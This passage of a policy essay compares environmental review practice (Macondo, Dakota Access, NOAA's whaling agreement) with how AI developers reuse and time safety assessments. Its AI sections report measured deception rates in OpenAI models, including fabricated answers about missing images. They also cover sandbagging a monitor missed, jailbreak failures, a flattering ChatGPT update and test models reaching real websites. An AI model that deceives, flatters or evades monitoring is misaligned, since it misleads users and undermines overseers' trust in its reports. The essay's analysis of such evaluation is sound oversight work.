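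Courts had allowed agencies to postpone studying large spills. The village of False Pass challenged a lease sale off Alaska because it wanted the government to study a spill of more than 100,000 barrels. In 1984, the Ninth Circuit replied that a lease sale was only a preliminary stage, and that information about such a spill would become available as companies surveyed and tested their tracts. In 2009, the D.C. Circuit declined to review the environmental statement for the five-year programme that included Macondo, because the programme had not yet committed any resources irreversibly. It suggested that challengers wait for the leasing stage. Both rulings make sense if someone studies the large spill later.

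In its assessment of Lease Sale 206, which included the Macondo site, MMS relied on the earlier statement and found no *new* significant impact. When BP submitted its exploration plan, MMS staff checked for shipwrecks, marine sanctuaries and other fixed features. According to the Council on Environmental Quality, they did not analyze spills or blowouts because the agency had dealt with those at the lease-sale stage. MMS approved the last drilling permit on April 15, 2010, the day BP applied for it and five days before the explosion.

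MMS did receive the information that the judges in the False Pass case had expected. BP estimated a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day, more than twice the actual peak flow. The company also claimed that it could respond to a spill of 300,000 barrels a day, and a separate MMS office compared the two figures. But neither figure appeared in the agency's environmental reviews or decision documents, and its environmental staff relied on a model of a 4,600-barrel spill.

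In August 2010, the council reported that MMS's process was not transparent and that the agency had not designed its exclusions to bring in spill analysis from earlier reviews. The exclusions dated from 1981 and 1986, before deepwater drilling became widespread. The council considered tiering a legitimate method, and it did not judge whether the reviews were adequate, partly because of lawsuits over the spill.

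Later documents also left out useful warnings. In a 2000 assessment of deepwater drilling, MMS estimated that stopping a blowout could take 60 to 120 days. BP needed about 12 weeks, which is within that range. The same assessment proposed evaluating measures to prevent and contain spills, but the council found none of them in the later reviews or in the conditions attached to the lease sale.

MMS's successor agency then required companies to submit blowout and worst-case scenarios, promised to analyse catastrophic spills, and expected to write an environmental assessment for each deepwater exploration plan. The administration also asked Congress to extend the legal 30-day limit for approving such plans. That limit only partly explains the exclusion because, as Alexander points out, MMS already wrote environmental assessments under the same limit for exploration plans outside the western and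 central Gulf.

A fuller review might not have prevented the explosion, since an agency can study the risk of a blowout and approve the well anyway. But it could have made officials ask, before BP started to drill, how the company would close a leaking well at that depth.

### Kern and the five-year rule

Two rules limit how far an agency can rely on earlier work. One comes from *Kern v. Bureau of Land Management* (2002), a Ninth Circuit case about a root disease that was killing Port Orford cedars in Oregon. The bureau had written an impact statement for managing a whole district of forest. For the disease, it relied on management guidelines that had never gone through a NEPA review. The court held that an agency may not tier to such a document because doing so, in the Council on Environmental Quality's summary, "circumvents the purpose of NEPA".

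The court also rejected the argument that the bureau could leave the disease to its reviews of individual timber sales. An agency must study an effect in the broad statement if it reasonably can, even if it will add detail later. This seems to conflict with the same court's False Pass ruling, but the cases differ in whether waiting would produce better information. Surveys and test wells can show how much oil a tract contains. The bureau already knew about the disease and how it spread, so it had little to gain by waiting.

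*Kern* helps when a reference leads to no real assessment, but it would have helped less at Macondo. MMS relied on a lease-sale statement that had gone through a full NEPA review and discussed spills, but the spill it covered was too small. The ruling is also binding only in the western states covered by the Ninth Circuit.

The other rule, which Congress added to NEPA in 2023, lets agencies rely on a broad review for five years without re-examining it, unless substantial new circumstances or information bear on the analysis. After five years, an agency must first re-evaluate the analysis and its assumptions. The rule applies only to broad reviews that someone could have challenged in court, so it might not cover a statement like the one for the five-year programme, which the D.C. Circuit had declined to review.

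An expiry date is easy to check, and it catches outdated reviews. But the lease-sale statement was only two years old when MMS approved BP's plan, and it had assumed too small a spill from the start. BP's worst-case figure might have counted as new information, but only if someone had compared it with the 4,600 barrels. The rule also governs what an agency may rely on in a later environmental assessment or full statement, and MMS wrote neither for BP's plan.

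### A data centre approved as a solar plant

A recent review can also cover the wrong project. In 2023, the Bureau of Land Management approved a solar plant with battery storage on 88.5 acres of federal land near Boulder City, Nevada. Two years later, the developer, Townsite Solar 2, asked to build a data centre there instead. *Judge halts data center construction on public land* (Solis, 2026) reports that the bureau approved the change in July 2026 without a new environmental analysis, reasoning that the data centre "is essentially like" the solar plant and would have similar effects.

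The bureau moved from one narrow review to another, with no broad programme above them, so this was not tiering in the strict sense. The reasoning has some merit for effects that depend on the site. Both projects would clear the same desert, so a survey of the plants and animals there could serve for either. But a solar plant produces electricity, while a data centre consumes large amounts of it and has to get rid of the heat. Even a careful review of the solar plant's operation could hardly have covered those effects.

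The city, two environmental groups and some residents appealed to the Interior Board of Land Appeals, which is part of the same department as the bureau. On September 1, the board suspended the approval. It found persuasive evidence that the bureau had acted arbitrarily in treating the two projects as "substantially the same", and judged that permanent harm was likely if construction went ahead before it decided the appeals. It combined the appeals, put them on a faster schedule and told the bureau to respond by September 21.

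The dispute appears to be unresolved. KSBY's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026), published on December 2, still calls the project disputed and cites the board's finding that regulators had probably broken environmental law. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Appeal Halts Public Lands Data Center in Nevada Before Construction Begins* (2026), a statement by one of the groups that appealed, predicts that other data centres proposed on public land in Nevada will now get rigorous reviews. This prediction is too confident, because the board has found only that the appeal is likely to succeed. But this would have been the first data centre on federal public land, so a final ruling could influence how the bureau handles the others.

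### One claim across three OpenAI cards

AI developers reuse assessments much faster than land agencies do. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, GPT-5.1 on November 12 and GPT-5.2 on December 11. For the original release, more than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours looking for problems. Nobody could repeat all that testing a month after the previous release, so the later documents refer back to the first one. OpenAI still does this, and its *Deployment safety* page lists several updates to GPT-6 models as addenda to earlier cards.

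OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines deception as an answer that misrepresents the model's reasoning or what it did. OpenAI used software to read the models' written reasoning in a large sample of conversations typical of real use. The software flagged about 2.1 percent of GPT-5's responses as deceptive, compared with 4.8 percent for an earlier model, o3. OpenAI also set traps, such as asking about an image after removing it. GPT-5 answered deceptively in 9 percent of those cases, and o3 in 87 percent.

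The table follows this claim and a few others through the next two releases. All percentages are deception rates for the "Thinking" versions, which reason at length before they answer.

| Subject | GPT-5, August | GPT-5.1, November | GPT-5.2, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception in typical use | 2.1% | No result | 1.6%; OpenAI adds 7.7% for GPT-5.1 |
| Missing images | 9% | No result | 88.8% with strict format instructions, 54% with lenient ones; about 34% for GPT-5.1 on both |
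| Coding tasks with obstacles | 17% | No result | 25.6%; 17.6% for GPT-5.1 |
| Broken web tool | 11% | No result | 9.1%; 9.4% for GPT-5.1 |
| Disallowed content and jailbreaks | Tested | Retested | Retested |
| Biological capability | Tested | Earlier risk level kept | Retested |
| Biological safeguards | Described | Cited | Cited |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the safety measures as "largely the same" as for GPT-5. It reports new results for disallowed content, jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's refusals) and images, but none for deception. Yet OpenAI had changed how the Thinking model decides how long to reason, and the deception monitor reads that reasoning. For the next 29 days, a customer looking for GPT-5.1's deception rate would have found only GPT-5's rate of 2.1 percent.

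The missing figure appeared in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the card for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.1's deception rate was 7.7 percent, more than three times the August figure for GPT-5. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI took the later measurements from pre-release trials of GPT-5.2 and may have tested a newer version of GPT-5.1 than the one it launched. But OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's rate as significantly lower than GPT-5.1's and only slightly lower than GPT-5's, which implies that deception became more common from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. OpenAI may have known this in November and not published it, or may not have measured it yet.

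The average for typical use also does not show a large change. GPT-5.2 was deceptive less often overall, but with missing images and strict instructions its rate was 88.8 percent, about as high as o3's had been. OpenAI says that some prompts demanded a particular format, such as a single whole number, and the model followed that instruction instead of admitting that it could not see the image. This can only be part of the reason, because the rate also rose from 34 to 54 percent when the format was lenient. A company that uses the model to read scanned invoices, some of which fail to load, would care much more about these figures than about the 1.6 percent.

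Even the improvement from 2.1 to 1.6 percent is uncertain. When OpenAI checked its monitor on GPT-5-era data, 81 percent of the responses the monitor flagged were deceptive, and it caught 84 percent of the deceptive ones. Multiplying the flagged rate by 0.81 and dividing by 0.84 gives an estimated true rate of about 2.0 percent for GPT-5. If the monitor caught only 64 percent of GPT-5.2's deceptive responses, and 81 percent of the responses it flagged were still deceptive, the true rate for GPT-5.2 would also be about 2.0 percent (1.6 × 0.81 ÷ 0.64), which would mean no improvement.

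This possibility is realistic. In April 2026, OpenAI added a section to the GPT-5.2 card reporting that the model's reasoning was somewhat harder to monitor than GPT-5's. The difference was largest in two groups of tests. One looked for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming, and OpenAI found what appeared to be real cases that the monitor had missed. Much of the difference in the other group may come from how OpenAI scored it. None of these tests measured the deception monitor on ordinary conversations, so they are a reason to recheck it but do not show that it had got worse.

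OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5 might help a novice cause severe biological harm, so it treated the model as "High" capability and applied extra safeguards. It kept that rating for GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.2, it reran the capability tests but referred readers to the August card for the safeguards. Relying on the earlier card is reasonable for filters that sit outside the model, provided they have not changed, but weaker for safeguards that depend on the model's own refusals, which training can alter.

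To its credit, OpenAI published the results that make its earlier reuse look bad, and it later resumed measuring deception. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it repeated the evaluations from the GPT-5 card to check for deterioration. It also added tests for two kinds of deception that its researchers had found in GPT-5.1, one of which was using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. Repeating the August tests in November might not have revealed either kind.

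### Anthropic's threshold for a new assessment

Anthropic took a more formal approach with Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. It published a long system card for Opus 4 in May 2025 and a short addendum for Opus 4.1 in August. Its safety policy at the time required a full new assessment only if a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

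Anthropic judged that Opus 4.1 met neither condition. It kept the same level of protection as for Opus 4 and relied on the earlier card for much of the description. It still reran a range of automated tests. On one, which measured how reliably the model refused harmful requests, the score rose from about 97 to about 99 percent. Unlike the GPT-5.1 addendum, the Opus 4.1 addendum included the rule Anthropic used to decide that a full assessment was unnecessary, so readers could disagree with the rule.

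One objection is that the rule measures how much a model has changed but not in what direction. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its model flatter users, combined a few changes to training and would probably have fallen well below both limits. A threshold like this suits dangers that grow with capability, such as help with weapons. For flattery or deception, a small change to what training rewards can matter more than a large increase in computing power.

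### When reuse is sound

Some reuse of earlier assessments is unavoidable, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI expressly allows it in some cases for similar models. An earlier safety result should still hold if the new version has the same capabilities, safeguards and use, and if someone has run a test that would have detected a relevant difference. If one of these conditions fails, the developer needs to retest only the claims that depend on it.

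**Capability** matters most when the earlier result was reassuring because the model could not do something. GPT-5.2 was considerably better at hacking tasks than GPT-5, so OpenAI could not have relied on GPT-5's scores to rule out a dangerous level of skill. It reran the tests and concluded that the new model was still below its threshold. At Macondo, the equivalent was how much oil the well could release, and MMS had an estimate from BP that was far higher than the reviews assumed.

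Safeguards with the same description can perform differently. OpenAI described its approach for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as before. But in its jailbreak test, GPT-5.2 Instant, the faster version, gave unsafe answers 12.2 percent of the time, compared with 2.4 percent for GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI attributes some of this to grading errors and the rest to what looks like a real decline in how the model handles illicit requests. It found the problem by retesting a safeguard that someone reading the description alone would have assumed was unchanged.

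**Use** is the condition that failed at Townsite, where the same land was put to a different use. A model's use can also change without any retraining. If a developer tested a model as a chatbot and a customer then connects it to a company's email, the results on rude or dangerous answers may still apply. But the chatbot tests could not have shown whether the model would follow malicious instructions hidden in an incoming message.

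**A test able to detect a difference** is the hardest condition to check from outside. Suppose the old model fails in 1 percent of conversations and the new one in 2 percent. In a test of 100 conversations each, the developer should expect one failure and two, which could easily be chance. For two failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of conversations needed with each model is roughly

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

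This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. With rates of 1 and 2 percent, *n* is about 2,300. A developer that ran 100 conversations and reported "no significant difference" would be accurate, but its test would probably have missed a doubling of the failure rate. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.1 addendum that its early measurements of bad responses in sensitive conversations have wide error bars.

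A larger test doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was still developing ways to evaluate how its models treat people in mental or emotional distress. On October 3, it replaced ChatGPT's default model and created new tests for mental health and emotional reliance for that update. In deliberately difficult mental-health conversations, the August model gave acceptable answers only 25 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for the October model. Repeating the August tests would not have revealed how poorly the August model handled these conversations. Outsiders also need to know what a test contains. Willison complained that the GPT-5.1 addendum gives almost no detail about its main benchmark beyond the category names.

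Comparing each model only with the one before it can also miss a gradual decline. Suppose a test can reliably detect a drop of 3 points, and five releases in a row each get 2 points worse. The total loss is 10 points, but no single comparison detects it. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 in this way and judged them to be on par, adding that most of the declines were not statistically significant. Scores do not always drift in one direction. On harassment, the Thinking models scored 0.815 for GPT-5, 0.747 for GPT-5.1 and 0.859 for GPT-5.2. But a developer can only know whether scores have drifted if it also compares each new model with a fixed earlier one.

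The August card gives a good example of careful reuse. GPT-5 Thinking Pro is the Thinking model with extra computing power when it answers. OpenAI told readers that it did not repeat its general safety tests on Pro because it considered the Thinking model's results a strong proxy. But it did run the biological tests on Pro, because extra computing power can raise scores on some capability tests and the Thinking model was already close to the threshold for biological risk.

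## Assessments completed after the decision

Sometimes an agency gets an assessment only after the project is under way, which is known as after-the-fact approval. Unlike an agency that reuses an old assessment, it has none to read before it acts. A late study may be as careful as an early one would have been, but money already spent on the project changes the choices the study can inform.

### What spending does to the choices

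Suppose the mine and its road would bring benefits worth 30, cost 20 to build, and have the same expected harm as before, 23.6. If nobody has started work, going ahead would lose 13.6 compared with doing nothing, so the agency should refuse. It should refuse whenever the expected harm is above 10.

Now suppose the company has already built everything. The 20 has been spent whatever the agency decides, and closing the mine would mean restoring the valley, which costs another 8. Running the mine brings 30 − 23.6 = 6.4, while closing it loses 8, so the agency should let it run. Closing it would make sense only if the expected harm were above 38. If the benefit is *B*, the building cost *C* and the cost of removal *R*, the expected harm needed to justify a refusal rises from *B* − *C* to *B* + *R*.

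The mine is no safer after construction and still accounts for most of the harm, but fewer facts about it could change the decision. A harm of 15, 25 or 35 would have been enough to stop the mine before construction but is not enough afterwards, so officials have less reason to pay for a study to find out which figure is right.

Alternatives also become impractical after construction, because moving the road to another valley then costs a whole second road instead of just the difference between the two routes. A late study can also omit harm that has already happened if it takes the damaged site as its starting point, as might happen with the felled trees at East Potomac Park.

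One advantage of a late assessment is that the assessor can measure some effects instead of predicting them, for example by sampling the stream below a working mine.

### The rule against irreversible commitments

The Ninth Circuit requires agencies to finish a NEPA review "before any irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources". Pouring concrete is plainly such a commitment. In *Metcalf v. Daley*, a dispute about whales, Trott (2000) decided for a divided court whether a promise can be one too.

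The Makah, a tribe on the coast of Washington State, had hunted gray whales for about 1,500 years, and an 1855 treaty protected their right to do so. They stopped in the 1920s, when commercial whaling had almost wiped out the whales. The government took gray whales off the endangered list in 1994, and the next year the tribe asked federal officials to seek an international quota of up to five whales a year.

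In March 1996, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) signed an agreement to propose the quota to the International Whaling Commission and to help manage the hunt. It had not written an environmental assessment. It promised one in July 1997, after a lawyer for two campaign groups complained, and published a draft 28 days later. On October 13, it signed a second, similar agreement with the tribe. On October 17, the day before the commission met, it issued the final assessment, with a finding of no significant impact.

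Judge Stephen Trott dated NOAA's commitment to support the Makah Tribe to March 1996. If the assessment had found a significant effect, NOAA would have had to write a full impact statement and might have broken its contract with the tribe, so it had a strong reason not to find one. The assessment described the decision still to be made as "whether to support the Makah Tribe", but NOAA had settled that more than a year earlier. NOAA could have avoided the problem by making its promise conditional on the result of the review.

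Under the court's narrow rule, an agency may start planning, and even name the option it prefers, before it finishes a review. In an earlier case, the court did not count the Forest Service's tentative schedule for its work as a commitment because the service was free to change it. NEPA doesn't require officials to be impartial, but they must still be able to reject a proposal.

Judge Andrew Kleinfeld dissented, arguing that NOAA could still say no. It had to complete a further regulatory process before any whaling could begin, and no court would have forced it to carry out the contract. The commission also seemed likely to refuse the quota, so an early assessment might have been wasted work. Kleinfeld compared assessing that early to booking the hall and paying the band before the couple is engaged. He also objected that the majority had found nothing wrong in the assessment itself, which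 ran to 200 pages with its supporting papers. He warned that if courts punish agencies for recording what they want, officials will stop writing it down.

Kleinfeld's test is easier to apply, since a judge can look up whether another approval is needed. But it works only if the later approval is a real decision, and NOAA had spent two years making a refusal awkward. He also suggested that courts look for faults in the text, but the text may not show what was left out. Trott noted that the assessment did not explicitly mention the decision to ask the commission for a quota, shared with Russia, of 620 whales over five years. In fairness to NOAA, about 600 of those were for a Siberian people who already had a quota.

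The court cancelled the finding, suspended the agreement and ordered a new assessment. It considered requiring a full impact statement, because an agency that has already announced its decision might not assess the impacts fairly. It instead required the government to prove that the second assessment was objective. The government again approved a hunt without a full statement, and in *Anderson v. Evans* the Ninth Circuit held that it should have prepared one.

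### The Dakota Access pipeline

The Dakota Access pipeline carries crude oil about 1,170 miles from North Dakota to Illinois. It passes under Lake Oahe, a reservoir on the Missouri River, half a mile upstream of the Standing Rock Sioux Reservation, which draws its drinking water from the lake. To cross the federal land there, the company needed an easement from the Army Corps of Engineers. Most of the route needed only state approval. Harvard EELP's *The Dakota Access Pipeline (DAPL)*, a timeline kept by the university's environmental law programme, puts 37 miles under the Corps' authority. It gives most of these dates:

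| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2015 | The company drafts a short assessment |
| July 2016 | The Corps finds no significant impact, given the planned safeguards |
| December 2016 | The Army withholds the easement pending further review |
| January 2017 | The Army announces a full study two days before a new president takes office |
| February 2017 | The Army drops the study and the Corps grants the easement |
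| June 2017 | Oil begins to flow; a judge finds gaps in the assessment |
| March 2020 | The judge orders a full study |
| July 2020 | The judge cancels the easement and orders the pipeline emptied |
| January 2021 | An appeals court upholds the cancellation but reverses the shutdown |
| December 2025 | The Corps finishes the full study |
| May 2026 | The Corps grants a new easement |

The Corps wrote a short assessment before it granted the first easement. The dispute was over the risk of a large spill into the lake, which the assessment treated too lightly. The tribes' experts pointed out that the leak detection system might miss a leak of less than 1 percent of the flow, or about 6,000 barrels a day. The Corps' worst case assumed that operators could detect a break and close the valves in about 13 minutes, while many experts expected it to take hours. At 570,000 barrels a day, about 5,100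 barrels pass a given point in 13 minutes, and almost 24,000 more pass in each additional hour.

The Corps replied that a spill was very unlikely. The D.C. Circuit's *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (2021) rejected this as a reason to skip the full study, because an agency must consider both the probability of a disaster and its consequences. No agency knowingly approves a nuclear plant or an offshore well that is likely to fail, so an exemption for unlikely disasters would cover most of the projects people worry about.

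By 2020, the main argument for keeping the pipeline open was that it was already running. The company estimated that a shutdown would cost up to $643 million in the second half of that year and $1.4 billion in 2021. In *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers*, Judge James Boasberg accepted that the losses would be serious but refused to let them decide the case (Boasberg, 2020). If they did, companies would learn to spend as much as possible as early as possible, then use that spending to argue against a shutdown. He warned that NEPA would lose its force if a company could "build first and consider environmental consequences later".

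Until then, environmental groups had stopped new pipelines but never undone an existing one, according to a law professor quoted in E&E News' *Dakota Access NEPA ruling may end 'build first' strategy*. The D.C. Circuit agreed with Boasberg about the incentives and left the easement cancelled, but it overturned the shutdown order because he had not made the findings needed for an injunction. The pipeline was therefore crossing federal land without legal permission, but no court order required it to stop. In May 2021, the Corps announced that it would let the oil flow while it finished the study.

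The Corps had told Boasberg that the study would take about thirteen months, but it took five years and nine months from his order. He had doubted that the Corps or the company would hurry if the oil kept flowing. The pandemic, a change of government and the tribe's withdrawal from the process may all have contributed to the delay, so it doesn't prove him right. But the pipeline earned money the whole time, so the company lost nothing by the delay.

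### The choices open before and after construction

Dakota Access (2015), the company that built the pipeline, wrote the first draft of the assessment for the Corps, which took responsibility for its content. In the draft, the company described "no action" as not building the pipeline and acknowledged that this would have no environmental impact of its own. It also considered a route about ten miles north of Bismarck, the state capital. Oil & Gas Journal's *Corps of Engineers lists options for fate of Dakota Access Pipeline* gives the options in the Corps' 2023 draft of the full study, which match the five in the final version.

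| Choice | November 2015, before construction | 2023 to 2026, with oil flowing |
|---|---|---|
| No oil under the lake | Do not build | Dig out about 7,500 feet of pipe over at least six years, or abandon it in place within one |
| Cross north of Bismarck | About 9 extra miles, plus 10 to 15 to avoid protected water sources | About 111 miles of new pipeline, with at least two years to get permits |
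| Use trucks or trains | Considered and rejected | Not among the five options |
| Cross under the lake | With the company's proposed safeguards | On the old terms, or with added conditions |

The effect of construction is clearest for the northern route. In 2015, choosing it would have meant building 19 to 24 miles more pipe than the company planned to build anyway. Ten years later, it meant building 111 miles of new pipe, because the company had already built the other route. The northern route considered in 2015 differed slightly from the later one, but not by enough to explain the gap.

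The Bismarck route was not obviously better in 2015 either. *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe* (2023), a note in the *Energy Law Journal*, attributes its rejection to concern for the city's water supply. The company's draft mentions protected water sources near Bismarck, but also wildlife refuges, conservation land, private tribal land, wetter ground and the extra cost. A full study in 2016 might have confirmed the lake crossing, but it would at least have compared the two routes while the cost of choosing either was still similar.

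The meaning of "no action" may also have changed between the draft and the final study. Law professor Victoria Sutton reports in an opinion piece for Native News Online that the final study used the term for denying the easement and removing the pipeline, whereas Harvard EELP counts "no action" separately from the five options in the 2023 draft. Sutton also quotes the Corps describing NEPA as "forward-looking, not remedial" to explain why it did not analyse every psychological effect of the pipeline on nearby communities. An agency that takes this view after construction can leave out the effects a project has already had on people.

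Refusal had also become more expensive for people outside the company. In 2016 nobody yet depended on the pipeline for income, but by 2025 it carried just under half of North Dakota's oil. *US Army Corps says oil should keep flowing through Dakota Access Pipeline* (Steurer and Dalrymple, 2025) reports the study's finding that a shutdown would cause permanent, "moderate to major" harm to the local economy. The Mandan, Hidatsa and Arikara Nation, whose reservation produces oil, told the Corps that a shutdown would cost it millions of dollars that help pay for health care and services for children and the elderly.

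The late study still improved the project. According to DRG News (2026), the new easement requires better leak detection, more monitoring of groundwater and surface water, and an independent expert review of the leak and detection systems. The company must also provide another water supply if a spill affects the lake, and plan food distribution for communities that hunt and fish there. Several of these conditions address weaknesses that the tribes' experts had identified, and the Corps might not have imposed them without the lawsuit.

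The Corps could also use the pipeline's record, which did not exist in 2016. The Corps found no spills under the lake or anywhere else along the main line, and 12 minor ones at above-ground facilities. This suggests that leaks are not frequent, but it is weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. Even if the chance of a spill under the lake were 30 percent a year, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in eight and a half years. The Corps' much lower estimate of the risk therefore has to rest on other evidence.

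The Standing Rock tribe says the study resolved none of its concerns. *Army Corps grants final approval for Dakota Access Pipeline* (Steurer, 2026) reports that a judge had dismissed the tribe's 2024 suit over the missing easement but noted that the tribe could sue again once the study was complete. Newsday reported in May that the tribe intended to keep fighting in federal court, and in June the tribe dropped its appeal in the 2024 case. If the tribe brought a new NEPA claim under the act of December 2026, it could no longer ask a court to cancel the easement, the one remedy it had won and kept.

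### Late assessments in Europe and India

European law accepts some late assessments, but on conditions that deal with two of the problems at Lake Oahe. In *Comune di Corridonia* (2017), Italian authorities had allowed biogas plants without first checking whether the plants needed an assessment, and wanted to check once they were running. The EU's Court of Justice held that a country may repair the omission afterwards if its rules don't give developers a way around the duty to assess first, and if the late assessment covers the effects since construction as well as future effects. Under the second condition, an assessor can't treat a cleared forest as part of the starting point.

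Ireland's planning law failed the first condition long before the court stated it in that form. It let developers apply for "retention permission" after they had built, in ordinary cases as well as exceptional ones. In 2008, the court ruled that this encouraged developers to skip the assessment. The same judgment covered the Derrybrien wind farm in County Galway, where Ireland had never required a proper assessment. Construction there had set off a large peat slide in 2003, which killed fish in the river below.

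Ireland still had not put this right eleven years later, so in 2019 the court fined it €5 million, plus €15,000 for every further day of delay, or about €5.5 million a year. The operator then applied for retrospective approval, which the Irish planning board refused in 2022. The owner, a state-controlled electricity company, decided to close the wind farm. Closing 70 working turbines also harms the environment, but the board had shown that a late review could still end in a refusal.

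Corridonia and Derrybrien also differ from Dakota Access in who paid for the delay. The Irish state had to pay the daily fine until it completed the review. At Lake Oahe, neither the Corps nor the company paid anything for each extra month.

Indian rules require an environmental clearance before work begins, but the government created routes for late clearance in 2017 and 2021. In *Vanashakti v. Union of India*, decided in May 2025, two Supreme Court judges struck down both routes and forbade the government to create new ones, but left existing late clearances in place. In November 2025, a three-judge bench of the same court withdrew that ruling by two votes to one and sent the case for a fresh hearing.

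The majority in November reasoned that the May judgment had overlooked earlier decisions allowing late clearance in some cases. It also worried that the government might have to demolish public projects worth about 200 billion rupees. Justice Ujjal Bhuyan, one of the two judges who had decided the case in May, dissented. The majority's worry is reasonable, since demolishing a finished hospital can be a poor way to protect the environment. But it is also the argument Boasberg feared, because developers can strengthen their case for permission by building more without it.

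### AI models released before their documents

An AI developer's main commitments are training a model, letting staff use it and releasing it. Some releases are easier to undo than a pipeline. OpenAI restored an earlier version of ChatGPT within days after an update made it flatter users. But a developer can't recall a model after people have downloaded its weights, and even a hosted model becomes harder to withdraw once businesses depend on it.

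Developers can publish a system card on launch day. OpenAI did so for GPT-5, as did Anthropic for Claude Opus 4. Several other releases in 2025 came without one:

| Release | Launch | Safety document | Delay | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, deep research | February 2 | February 25 | 23 days | The card came when access widened beyond the most expensive plan |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | April 16 | 22 days | The first release was "experimental" |
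| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | April 14 | No system card | – | It was "not a frontier model" |
| xAI, Grok 4 | July 9 | August 20 | 42 days | No public explanation at launch |

Both written explanations concern which releases need a model card. Google told TechCrunch that it would publish one when Gemini 2.5 Pro became generally available, though it had opened the experimental version to free users within a week. OpenAI told TechCrunch why GPT-4.1 had no card, and a month later put some of the model's safety results on a web page. "Experimental" is a reasonable label for a trial with a few hundred testers, but when anyone can use the product, the label describes the developer's plans and gives little indication of the public's exposure. The developer also chooses the label, much as a New York employer decides whether its hiring software needs an audit.

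A developer may have tested a model before release even if it published the model card late. Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it, and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had evaluated Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. If so, the developers had the results when they decided to release the models, and only outsiders lacked them. A business choosing a model in July 2025 could compare Grok 4's test scores with those of rival models on the day of release, but had to wait six weeks for the safety results. By then it might have built its product around the model, and switching would have cost more.

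Publishing first can also be a poor choice if it means publishing a document with little detail. The first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card was a few pages long, and critics complained that it contained little about dangerous capabilities. Some laws now set deadlines for such documents, which makes it easy to check whether they were published on time, but not whether their content is adequate.

In OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations, the tests themselves came late. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares ChatGPT's default model of August 15 with its October replacement. It appeared on October 27, 81 days after the launch of GPT-5 and 24 days after the update it measures. OpenAI reports that, with help from more than 170 mental health experts, it cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 percent.

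Readers of the August card knew that these measurements were missing, but not how poor the results would be. By the time OpenAI published the figures, the model with the worse results was no longer the default, so readers could use them only to judge the improvement. A person in distress who used ChatGPT in September would have needed the figures then. One benefit of the delay was that OpenAI fixed the model without waiting to finish the document. A developer that finds a serious fault should repair it at once, but it can tell users about it on the same day.

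### A face-recognition app already in use

Government bodies can also deploy AI before they assess its impact. Mobile Fortify is an app that lets US immigration officers photograph someone with a phone and search for the face in government records. According to the Department of Homeland Security's inventory of its AI systems, which *Wired* reported on in January 2026, Customs and Border Protection began using the app in early May 2025, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) got access on May 20. Both agencies listed the app as deployed and "high-impact", but ICE listed its impact assessment as still to be completed, eight months after officers had started using the app.

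The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum requires agencies to complete an impact assessment before they deploy a high-impact system. It also gives them a year, until April 3, 2026, to put its minimum safeguards in place. ICE could therefore argue that in January it had not yet missed a deadline. That argument is weak for a system ICE introduced after the memorandum, because the year was most useful for older tools that agencies would otherwise have had to switch off. Either way, officers used the app on real people without a finished assessment.

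ICE could disable the app in a day, but what officers do with its results may be irreversible. If the app wrongly matches a citizen to a deportation order and officers detain that person, a later assessment can improve the matching, but the person can't get back the time in custody. An assessment that looked only at future use would leave those detentions out. European law forbids the same kind of omission when assessing a biogas plant.

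### Reviews before each commitment

A developer can avoid some of these problems by reviewing a model more than once, before each step that is expensive or hard to undo. Suppose a model would be worth 80, and would cost 60 to train and 5 to release. At a review before training, the developer should stop the project if the expected harm is above 15. At a review between training and release, the developer should stop it only if the expected harm is above 75, because the 60 has already been spent. The early review is stricter, but the developer knows much less at that stage about what the model will be able to do.

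Small trials can reduce this ignorance before most of the money is spent, as a test well does for an oil company. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* quotes OpenAI's August 2026 statement that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned run while it trained smaller models, checked its safeguards and gathered "more evidence of alignment before proceeding". At that point it could still cancel the large run without having paid for it.

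Staff use is the next commitment, and a review timed for public release comes too late to cover it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on hard tasks for long periods. The company gave a limited number of staff access, saw new kinds of failure that its tests before then had missed, and paused access. It then used the failures to build new tests. Limited internal use was a safeguard here, because OpenAI found the failures before it offered the model to the public. But a model can affect outsiders before release, as Anthropic's models did when they reached real websites from internal tests.

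In November 2026, OpenAI set out a more formal sequence in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. In this sequence, an assessment can influence OpenAI's decision, whereas a system card published at launch comes too late to affect that launch.

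The weak point is that OpenAI both carries out the reviews and decides what follows from them. Customers and regulators can judge whether a review came in time only if they know when it finished, when the model moved to the next stage, and whether the reviewers could have stopped that move. Promises made in the meantime also matter, because a developer that announces a launch date to customers before the last review is in much the same position as NOAA in 1996, unless it makes clear that the date depends on the result.

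## Rules that brought omitted effects back into environmental reviews
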